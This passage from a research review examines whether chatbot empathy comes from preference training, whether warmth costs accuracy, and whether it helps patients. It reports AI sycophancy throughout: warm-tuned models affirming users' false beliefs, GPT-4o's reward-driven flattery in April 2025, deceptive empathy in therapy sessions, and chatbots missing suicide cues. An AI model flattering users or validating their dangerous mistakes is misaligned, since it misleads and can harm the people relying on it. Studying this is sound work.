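| None | 60.1 | 10.4 |
| Imitating human replies | 38.2 | 5.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o mini's replies | 58.8 | 11.2 |
| General-purpose reward model | 62.3 | 11.6 |
| PERM | 66.6 | 12.7 |

More than 70% of participants in a blinded user study also preferred PERM's replies, so its gain isn't just the result of training with one LLM judge and scoring with another. Training on a measure of empathy doesn't always work this well. In the DPO study, it raised reflection scores, but readers didn't prefer the resulting replies. PERM's reward was also designed to target empathy, so its success shows that a reward can make a model more empathetic, but not whether ordinary annotators' choices did so in commercial chatbots.

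The general-purpose reward model is more relevant to that question, because nobody built it to score empathy. Training on it raised the overall score by 2.2 points and warmth by 1.2, as we would expect if people's general preferences somewhat favored warmth. The gain is small, though. When Wang and colleagues ran the starting model eight times without this training and kept its best result, it scored 61.6. The starting model had already been through preference training, so it may have had less room to improve.

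The collapse after imitating human replies shows that SFT can make a model colder as well as warmer, depending on who writes the example replies. These replies came from EmpatheticDialogues, where the listeners often wrote a single casual line, and the model learned to write like them. The result is only weak evidence against Thornton, who credits the blending of many people's writing, because this training taught the model to imitate one narrow and rather poor sample.

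### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a commercial chatbot changing after its developer changed the reward was an accident. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model became noticeably more sycophantic, not only flattering users but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

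OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the update had added this signal and that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. OpenAI described the resulting replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that OpenAI's tests before the release did not detect the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users who tried it in a trial liked it, and the company released it.

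This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. Users approved of supportive replies, the reward reflected their approval, and the model became too supportive. It is also evidence that the direction of the effect depends on the reward, since the company's older signal had apparently been limiting sycophancy.

However, the episode can't explain why people find chatbots empathetic in general, because clinicians were already rating ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic than physicians' in 2023, two years before this update. The thumbs ratings also came from users, whereas annotators in ordinary preference training compare two replies under written instructions. Finally, OpenAI gave its explanation after the update had failed, and it didn't publish a version that differed only in the thumbs signal.

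### The missing comparison

To measure what human feedback adds, researchers would have to change the feedback and keep everything else the same. They could start with several copies of one model after SFT. One copy would get no preference training, another would train on ordinary human choices, and a third would train on the same choices with enough pairs removed that the warmer reply won exactly half the time. The remaining pairs should match the full set as closely as possible in accuracy, length and topic, because otherwise the third copy might also lose something else that annotators liked.

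If the second copy became much warmer and the third didn't, people's taste for warmth would be the cause. If both became equally warm, annotators would be rewarding something that tends to accompany warmth. If neither became warmer than the untrained copy, the warmth must have come from an earlier stage. To find out which stage, the researchers could repeat the SFT without the sympathetic openings in the example replies, and test the base model by having it continue the first few words of a reply, as Soligo and colleagues did.

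Every copy would answer the same messages. Coders would measure expressed empathy by counting tactics such as validation, and the people who wrote the messages would rate perceived empathy without knowing which copy had replied. The researchers should also record the rewards given to the starting model's warm and plain replies, since the covariance formula uses the gap between them to predict the change.

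None of the studies above made this comparison for empathy. A university group could do it with a model the size of OLMo-2 7B, but the result might not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers train much larger models on different data. Those developers already have intermediate versions of their models, so they could run the simplest part of the test, scoring each version's replies to the same messages, without training anything new.

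## Checking whether warmth costs accuracy and candour

Whichever stage of training makes a chatbot warm, a high empathy score doesn't show that its replies are true. A reply can comfort someone and confirm a dangerous mistake. Suppose that the woman waiting for her biopsy result writes again two days later: "Still nothing. If it were cancer they'd have rung by now, so I must be fine. I can't face calling them." A chatbot could answer in any of these ways:

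| Kind of reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Cold and correct | "That doesn't follow. Results can be late whatever they show. Ring the clinic today." |
| Warm and correct | "Two days of waiting is horrible, and I can see why you dread that call. But a late result could be good or bad, so you do need to ring. Could someone sit with you while you do it?" |
| Warm and wrong | "Two days of waiting is horrible, and I can see why you dread that call. You're right, they'd have rung by now if it were serious. Be kind to yourself and try to let it go." |

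Both warm replies open with the same sentence, so they would get similar scores for expressed empathy. The woman might even rate the wrong one higher, because it tells her what she hopes to hear. The replies differ in whether they accept her conclusion, and a reply can reject that conclusion while still validating her dread.

Raters may not mark down wrongful agreement either. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for judging replies that have no single right answer, found that people associated the excitement component of sycophancy with positive impressions of the AI, but not the obsequiousness component.

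### Five models trained to sound warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether warmth itself leads to mistakes. The researchers took 1,617 conversations between users and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's 3,667 replies more empathetic, informal and validating without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

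Each model answered questions from four tests before and after this training: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medicine) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods). The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), a warm model answers a question about coughing to stop a heart attack with "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

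The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points. This is more than the average increase on any of the four tests, so the range probably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

The researchers also added a sentence to the questions in which the user expressed a mood, an attitude to the chatbot or how much was at stake. In some versions the user suggested a wrong answer as well. These are some of the gaps between warm and original models:

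| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap more than any other single context, while anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's wrong belief. However, sycophancy probably accounts for only about four points of the 11-point gap, because in the same analysis warm models made 6.8 points more errors even when the user expressed no belief or emotion.

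Several checks suggest the training hadn't simply damaged the models. On tests of broad knowledge and school maths, the warm versions did about as well as the originals, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

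In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. These "cold" models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The researchers also used a system prompt to tell the three original models to be warm, without fine-tuning them. Accuracy fell again, but by less than with warm fine-tuning, and not on every test.

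### The same conversations without the warmth

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks that don't resemble the new training text, a problem called distribution shift. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Letian Shi, Kanwal Mehreen and colleagues argue that this could explain much of what Ibrahim and colleagues found. They therefore fine-tuned models on the original replies with no change of tone, a control that the first study lacked.

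They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models of about 8 billion parameters. Besides the no-tone version, each model had a uniformly warm version, trained with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions, and an adaptive one. The adaptive training data used a direct style for factual questions, a firm one for correcting users, a professional one for medical and other high-stakes topics, and a warm one for emotional support. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, as the share of answers that were correct or honest, except in the last row:

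| Test | Before training | No tone change | Uniformly warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| MedQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| CounselBench (empathy, 1 to 5) | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 | 3.36 |

The no-tone version lost 0.14 on GSM8K and 0.09 on TruthfulQA, although nobody had made its training data warmer. The other two models, Qwen3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, showed a similar pattern. All four of Ibrahim and colleagues' tests have counterparts here (their Disinfo questions come from MASK), giving 12 comparisons across the three models. The warm version scored higher than the no-tone version in seven and was never more than 0.04 behind.

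The uniformly warm version of each model scored lower on MASK than the adaptive version (0.42 against 0.70 for Llama, 0.65 against 0.68 for Qwen3 and 0.57 against 0.72 for DeepSeek). Llama's uniformly warm version also did worse on TruthfulQA, MedQA and a test of safe replies, and Qwen3's did worse on GSM8K (0.80 against 0.91). But the adaptive versions lost the gain in empathy. All three scored lower on CounselBench than before training, even though a warm tone suits its mental health questions.

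A smaller training set, drawn from tasks like those in the tests, did much less damage. With it, uniformly warm Llama lost only 0.01 on GSM8K and nothing on TruthfulQA. Its MASK score still fell from 0.50 to 0.27, and the warm versions of the other two models also became less honest on this test. The adaptive versions did better on MASK for all three models. This experiment didn't include a no-tone version, so it can't show how much neutral training would have reduced honesty.

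Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on PERM's three empathy scores. The model's score on CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its scores fell from 0.35 to 0.29 on TriviaQA and from 0.26 to 0.20 on MASK, but stayed at 0.87 on GSM8K. This was a single run of one model. It also had no neutral control, so their objection to the first study applies here too.

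### Which findings survive

Three fairly large models didn't get much worse after cold training on these conversations, which is evidence that the conversations alone don't explain the damage. But a concise, direct style might itself help a model answer factual questions and so hide some of the damage. The no-tone control avoids that problem, but its replies were ChatGPT's originals, whereas the warm replies had been rewritten, which may have improved them in other ways. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and a higher learning rate, so their training could do more harm.

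The result for Llama 8B is the weakest part of the first study. Llama 8B is the only model that both teams fine-tuned, it lost general knowledge in Ibrahim and colleagues' check, and it had no cold version. The three larger models still did worse after warm training than after cold training. Neither team trained a no-tone version of those models, so nobody knows how much of their decline came from warmth.

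Prompts offer cleaner evidence because they don't change a model's weights, so they can't make it forget anything. Shi and colleagues' own prompting results partly support the study they criticise. With the same warmth instructions given as a system prompt, Llama 8B's score fell from 0.74 to 0.58 on TruthfulQA and from 0.55 to 0.43 on MedQA, but rose from 0.39 to 0.65 on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini's TriviaQA score fell from 0.73 to 0.62, though the strict marking may have rejected some correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. With a different prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics, GPT-4o mini scored 0.75. So warmth can cause errors, but how many depends on the model, the task and whether the warmth applies to everything.

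The finding about sadness is less certain. When Shi and colleagues added sad sentences to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama 8B's score fell by 0.14, while the score of the version with warm, task-matched training fell by only 0.05. This is the reverse of what we would expect from the first study, but the comparison used only 100 questions. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test consists mostly of questions about opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, so its results don't contradict the finding that warm models accept more factual mistakes. That finding still needs to be checked with a no-tone control.

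### Checking the empathy scores

Shi and colleagues trained four small empathy evaluators on about 45,000 texts with existing empathy scores, including conversations and essays about the news. One evaluator assigns each text to one of five empathy levels, and the other three predict a numerical score.

To validate the evaluators, the researchers generated several replies to each question. One was empathetic, one was detached but had similar length and content, and one was short and neutral. People rated single replies from 1 to 5, and nobody rated two replies to the same question. The median ratings then determined which reply in a pair was more empathetic. This is how often some of the evaluators agreed, along with two LLM judges and SocioT Warmth, the automatic score that Ibrahim and colleagues had used to track warmth during training:

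| Evaluator | Empathetic or detached reply | Empathetic or short neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Five-level classifier | 61% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 100% |
| Plain regression | 58% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 99% |
| SocioT Warmth | 51% | 12% |

The better evaluators' overall agreement, close to 80%, therefore averages over a large difference between easy and hard pairs. Counting near-ties as disagreements lowers the figures for the hard pairs, but the evaluators clearly struggled when length and content were similar. A developer who makes a small change to a model's tone needs to compare pairs like these.

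SocioT Warmth did worst, and appears to give very short replies higher scores. It scored "OK." above a message of sympathy with an offer to listen. This doesn't invalidate the first study, because people had also judged its models to be warmer, but the score is a poor way to compare replies of different lengths. On the models with task-matched training, the six other evaluators gave the uniformly warm version the highest score in 17 of 18 comparisons.

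### Empathy for any identity

An evaluator that scores only empathy would also miss the failures that Cuadra and colleagues found in 2024, when they tested how chatbots' displays of empathy varied with who the user claimed to be. They put each of 65 identities into three messages. Most of the identities came from categories such as race, religion, disability and housing, and some were harmful ideologies such as Nazism. In one message, the user insults the chatbot, mentions low self-esteem and demands a compliment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each message with and without an instruction to be empathetic, giving 780 combinations.

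The models showed as much empathy to people who professed homophobia as to gay people, and sometimes refused to answer someone who said they were neurodivergent. In a preliminary test, a user who mentioned being a Nazi wrote that life felt pointless. When the researchers added an instruction before this message, the reply did not condemn Nazism.

A chatbot can reasonably comfort a despairing Nazi, as a crisis-line volunteer would, but it would be wrong to endorse the ideology. Cuadra and colleagues found that the models they tested could be encouraging about such identities. They collected only one reply per combination, and the models are now old, so the study shows that these failures happened but gives little idea of how often.

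### Rewards from users who want agreement

Training for empathy doesn't have to make a model agree with users who are wrong. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained Qwen2.5 7B in conversations with simulated users, whose emotional reactions set the reward. (This is not the team behind EMPA.) The researchers varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from 0% to 50%. They then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers ask if they are in the wrong, using the community's verdict as the correct answer.

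Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the people who were at fault. With no validation-seeking users in training, that figure stayed between 34% and 36%. It rose by three to four points for every ten-point increase in these users' share, as we would expect from Shapira and colleagues' covariance result. Wrongful endorsements rose almost as much for people who asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as for people who didn't (13 points).

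Signal detection theory can show whether such a model has lost the ability to recognise fault or has become readier to endorse everyone. Let H be the share of blameless people it endorses and F the share of people at fault it endorses. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The original model endorsed 61% of blameless people and 34% of people at fault, so d′ is 0.69 and c is 0.07. A model that endorsed 78% and 53% would have almost the same d′ (0.70), but its c would be −0.42, and a lower c means the model endorses people more readily. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of shift in the trained models, which told the two groups apart at least as well as before but endorsed more people in both. The emotional intelligence test EQ-Bench3 didn't detect the change.

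### A test set with three scores

Recent models can fail in either direction. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, score sycophancy and apt validation separately in ten-turn conversations with simulated users. A validation failure might be ignoring a fear that the user has disclosed, or exaggerating it. These are the failure rates for two models, in per cent:

| Model and instruction | Sycophancy | Validation |
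|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 |

If we measured only sycophancy, the accuracy instruction would seem to have no drawbacks. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, cut sycophancy by about half or more in four models without increasing validation failures. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well on other tests. They also favoured scenarios that another model had failed, so these rates are higher than we would expect in ordinary use.

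A hospital or developer could build a simpler test from the kinds of message its own users send. It would take 250 situations and write four versions of each, varying whether the user's claim is right or wrong and whether the user is distressed. In the right version of the biopsy message, for example, the woman might say that the silence proves nothing and that she ought to ring. An expert would write down the correct facts and advice before anyone sees a reply. Each reply would then get three scores:

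| Score | Question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Does the reply recognise what this person feels, without exaggerating it? | People like the intended users |
| Accuracy | Are the facts and advice correct? | An expert, using the written answers |
| Apt disagreement | Does the reply correct a wrong claim and accept a right one? | A trained coder who knows which claims are right |

Separate scores would show that the cold reply to the woman fails only on empathy and that empathy is the only test the warm but wrong reply passes. The scores should not be averaged, because a high empathy score could then offset dangerous advice. The report should give how often the chatbot agrees with both right and wrong claims, because a chatbot that contradicts everyone would look candid if only the wrong claims were counted.

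Some messages should also include a request for honesty or a claimed identity, and some conversations should continue for several turns while the user insists. In FIGS, 94% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. To find out whether warmth training caused a change, a developer should also train no-tone and cold copies on the same conversations.

The number of test messages also matters. With 100 messages and an error rate of about 20%, chance alone can move the measured rate by eight percentage points either way, more than the average effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. With 1,000 messages, the margin is about two and a half points.

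## Testing whether perceived empathy helps patients

A chatbot could score well for empathy, accuracy and appropriate disagreement and still do nothing for its users' health. Suppose the woman with the late biopsy result reads a warm and correct reply and feels understood. She then admits, for the first time to anyone, that she doesn't mean to go back to the clinic whatever the result is. The chatbot talks through her fears about treatment with her, she rings the clinic, and early treatment works. Anyone who claims that a chatbot's empathy is clinically useful needs evidence for every step of a chain like this: the patient perceives empathy, discloses more or trusts the helper more, takes up a suitable treatment, and then improves.

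The chain can break anywhere. She might feel understood and disclose nothing, or feel so much calmer that she stops thinking about the clinic. Even if every step works, the effect shrinks along the way. Suppose that warm wording raises perceived empathy by 0.87 standard deviations, the pooled gap in Howcroft and colleagues' review, and that a rise of one standard deviation at any step causes a rise of 0.3 at the next. The effect on her health would be:

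0.87 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

This example shows that a large gap in ratings is compatible with a negligible effect on health. It isn't a forecast, because the 0.3 is invented and empathy might also help more directly, for instance by calming someone enough to sleep. Studies in which people rate text measure only perceived empathy, and most don't use the patients themselves as raters.

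### Empathy and outcomes in human care

Research on human therapists gives the best reason to expect a benefit. In *Therapist Empathy and Client Outcome* (2018), Robert Elliott and colleagues pooled 82 samples with about 6,000 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and how well the client did, which means empathy is associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The strength of the bond between therapist and patient, which psychologists call the therapeutic alliance, also predicts outcomes. Quartz (2026) describes an analysis of 295 studies, with more than 30,000 patients, in which it was one of the most consistent predictors of whether treatment worked.

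Elliott and colleagues found that clients' own sense of the therapist's empathy predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately the therapist identified the client's feelings. This is encouraging for chatbots because, if the perception of empathy is itself what helps, it may matter less whether a therapist or a chatbot produces it.

Correlations can't show that perceived empathy helps patients. Patients who are already recovering may remember their therapist as warm, and therapists probably find it easier to be warm to a patient who turns up and tries. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* followed psychotherapy inpatients and found that their motivation and the empathy they perceived both predicted success in the same statistical model. Motivation therefore doesn't fully explain the link between empathy and success,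 but some unmeasured difference between patients might.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, and they show a smaller effect. In *Effects of Empathic and Positive Communication in Healthcare Consultations* (2018), Jeremy Howick and colleagues pooled trials in which some practitioners communicated more empathetically than others. Those practitioners' patients had better outcomes, such as pain and anxiety, by 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). Elliott and colleagues' correlation is equivalent to a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations, roughly three times as large. The settings and outcomes differ, but we would expect a gap like this if only part of the correlation were causal. The trials may overstate the effect of empathy alone, because a practitioner who tries to be more empathetic may also explain more or stay longer.

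*Empirical Modeling of Therapist–Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) used language models to score nearly 2,000 hours of therapy transcripts. Clients disclosed more and expressed more emotion when therapists showed empathy, and also when therapists asked and probed (exploration). The published version, *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, compared what clients said with what the therapist had said just before, which makes it less likely that the disclosure came first. It treated exploration as separate from empathy because the two formed distinct patterns in the data. This distinction matters for chatbots because their individual replies are full of validation and seldom contain a question.

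### Therabot

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot is Heinz and colleagues' *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). The team, at Dartmouth College, had trained the chatbot, Therabot, on conversations written by mental health experts. The trial included 210 American adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the other half went on a waiting list. These are the average changes in symptom scores, each on its own scale, where a fall is an improvement:

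| Problem | Therabot, after 4 weeks | Waiting list, after 4 weeks | Reported standardised difference (4 and 8 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.1 | −2.6 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Anxiety | −2.3 | −0.1 | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Risk of eating disorder | −9.8 | −1.7 | 0.63 to 0.82 |

Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients in other research had rated theirs with human therapists. In *A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents*, Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) point out that Therabot's effects were about as large as those of face-to-face therapy, but leave open whether they are "a fortunate anomaly".

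The trial is good evidence that the treatment as a whole helped, but it can't show that empathy caused the improvement, because the people on the waiting list went without everything else as well. Therabot's users got hours of attention, information about their condition and exercises based on established therapy. They also had a reason to expect improvement, while the people on the waiting list knew they were still waiting. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be at risk. High alliance ratings don't show that empathy was the cause either, since alliance questionnaires also cover agreement on goals and tasks, and people who are getting better may rate any helper more highly.

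A newer trial, published in *JAMA Network Open*, has the same difficulty with alliance. It compared 12 weeks on a conversational AI platform with face-to-face group therapy for distressed students. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), the AI group had lower anxiety at the end. Students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI used it more, and improved more through that use. But the researchers didn't assign students to stronger or weaker alliances, so those who felt a stronger one may have differed in other ways.

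### Chatbots against books and other chatbots

An active control gives the comparison group something useful to do. In a 2017 trial that Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues describe, 70 students used either the chatbot Woebot or a self-help book on depression. After two weeks, Woebot's users had improved by 0.44 standard deviations more than the book's readers. Woebot followed a script, so it could not write new consoling messages for each user. Its scripted lines could still be kind, but the result suggests that a chatbot can reduce symptoms without the fluent empathy of today's chatbots.

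Pooled results are consistent with this. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.43 standard deviations on average. The most reliable effect came from chatbots that select prepared replies. Generative chatbots may have a large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A review of chatbots that use it, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, found a benefit of 0.40 for depression and almost none for anxiety (0.03).

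McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. They randomly assigned 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression to take the same six-week CBT course either as a static workbook or through Limbic Care, an app with a chatbot. The chatbot adapted the exercises to the user's own problems and also offered open-ended, empathetic conversation.

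People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but the two groups' symptoms improved by similar amounts. Groups of this size gave the trial a good chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, though dropout would reduce that chance. So conversation, personalisation and empathy together probably added little to the average user's recovery. This is more believable because the researchers had developed the app and so had reason to favour it. Anxiety fell more among users who chose the app's guided sessions, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

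In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), 147 adults spent three weeks with a specialised therapy chatbot, with ordinary ChatGPT, or with neither. Both chatbot groups improved more than the third group on one depression questionnaire, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations, but not significantly more on a second depression questionnaire or on anxiety or well-being. The two chatbot groups didn't differ significantly on any measure, but with 44 and 60 people in them, the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about half a standard deviation or more. It therefore can't show that therapeutic technique is unnecessary.

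### A warm chatbot against a cold one

None of those trials varied warmth on its own. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came much closer to doing so. They found a pattern of internal activity in Llama 3.1 70B that made it friendlier, then added or subtracted different amounts of that pattern as the model wrote, producing five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and sociable. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

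These are the average differences between people who had the warmer versions and people who had the colder ones. The first six outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by and connected to the AI | +10.3 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal information | +2.5 |
| Relying on the AI between sessions | +2.7 |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 |
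| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The effect shrank at each step, as in the calculation with invented numbers. Warmth made people feel a good deal more understood and slightly more willing to disclose, but it didn't make them healthier. The confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average effect. If ratings of feeling understood had a standard deviation of 25 points, the warm versions raised them by about 0.4 standard deviations. If Elliott and colleagues' correlation of 0.28 were wholly causal and also applied to chatbots, that increase should have improved emotional health by about 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.11, which is well outside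 the interval.

This result doesn't prove that warmth is useless to patients. The participants were a cross-section of the public, many had little distress to relieve, and half talked about British politics. The warm versions also joked, talked about themselves and claimed experiences they couldn't have had, so the trial tested friendliness more than empathy.

The study also shows that a single session can be misleading. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in their first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at parting from the AI grew. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence, which is not a diagnosis, because their ratings showed that they wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead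 of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

The topic of conversation also had a small effect. People who talked about their feelings for a month ended with worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They didn't do worse than people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect they missed out on a benefit more than they were directly harmed. That comparison is weaker because people weren't randomised between the two studies.

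### Skill as well as tone

If empathy alone does little, a chatbot's usefulness may depend on its other skills. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Arthur Bran Herbener, Robert Zachariae and colleagues, tested these skills in complete sessions. Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry or perfectionism, each had a 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. A second model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot when to move from getting acquainted to analysing the problem, trying an exercise and closing.

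Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists. The maximum score is 66, and 40 counts as competent. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. The difference was not statistically significant when the chatbot was compared with the six most rigorous of those studies.

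The chatbot did better than the human therapists at general skills such as conveying empathy and working collaboratively, but it was weaker at identifying the beliefs behind a problem, helping people discover things for themselves, and fitting the technique to the person. When these scores are averaged, warmth can make up for poor technique, but it may not do so in a patient's recovery. The raters also knew they were scoring an AI, and the human scores came from other studies with other patients. Herbener told Dolan that skill in a session is not the same as effectiveness, and that measures for chatbots may need to account for their tendency to affirm users too much.

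Other comparisons of whole sessions have found almost the reverse. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), psychologists compared sessions led by human peer counsellors with versions in which a language model took the counsellor's place. They found the human sessions strong on empathy, alliance and collaboration. But the client's lines came from the original sessions, so no client could respond to the model. Older models also did badly on technique. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes a study in which 75 raters preferred a psychiatrist's text-based CBT to that of ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. A later study of role-played sessions, *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026), again found models limited in empathy and consistency. The results vary with the model, the prompt and the humans it is compared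 with, so Herbener and Zachariae's chatbot shouldn't be taken to represent all chatbots.

Experts who read single answers also find warmth mixed with weak judgement. For CounselBench (2025), Yahan Li and colleagues asked 100 mental health professionals to assess answers from GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini and human therapists to questions people posted online. The models did well on several qualities, including empathy. But the professionals often found the models' answers too general for the person asking, and flagged some for giving medical advice that should come from a clinician. Language models used as judges overrated the answers and missed safety problems that the professionals caught.

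Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) tested harder cases in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They described people with various conditions and asked models questions such as how willing they would be to work closely with each person. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards those with depression, and newer, larger models were no better. In a second experiment, the team gave models and commercial therapy chatbots messages that suggested delusions, suicidal thoughts or other serious symptoms. Even the better models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human therapists.

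In one of these tests, a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York. A chatbot on a commercial support platform said it was sorry about the job and then described a bridge. A rater looking only for sympathy would find it in that reply, even though the chatbot missed the possible suicide risk. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well recognise the risk, but a developer would have to show that with the same kind of test.

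Problems also occur when models are explicitly told to provide CBT. Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University studied 110 sessions between peer counsellors and such models, along with 27 simulated sessions. Their study, summarised in Psychiatric News' *Chatbot Psychotherapists Prone to Serious Ethical Violations*, lists 15 ethical risks. One is deceptive empathy, in which phrases such as "I understand" create a false sense of connection, though the same phrase would seldom count as a violation if a human therapist used it.

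### Loneliness and dependence

Most people who confide in a chatbot aren't in a course of therapy, so effects on everyday life matter too. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 adults. Participants used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

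Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or holidays. The differences between groups are more informative, but they were tiny. In an analysis that adjusted for time spent using the chatbot, people who discussed personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than people who could choose their topics. They were also slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

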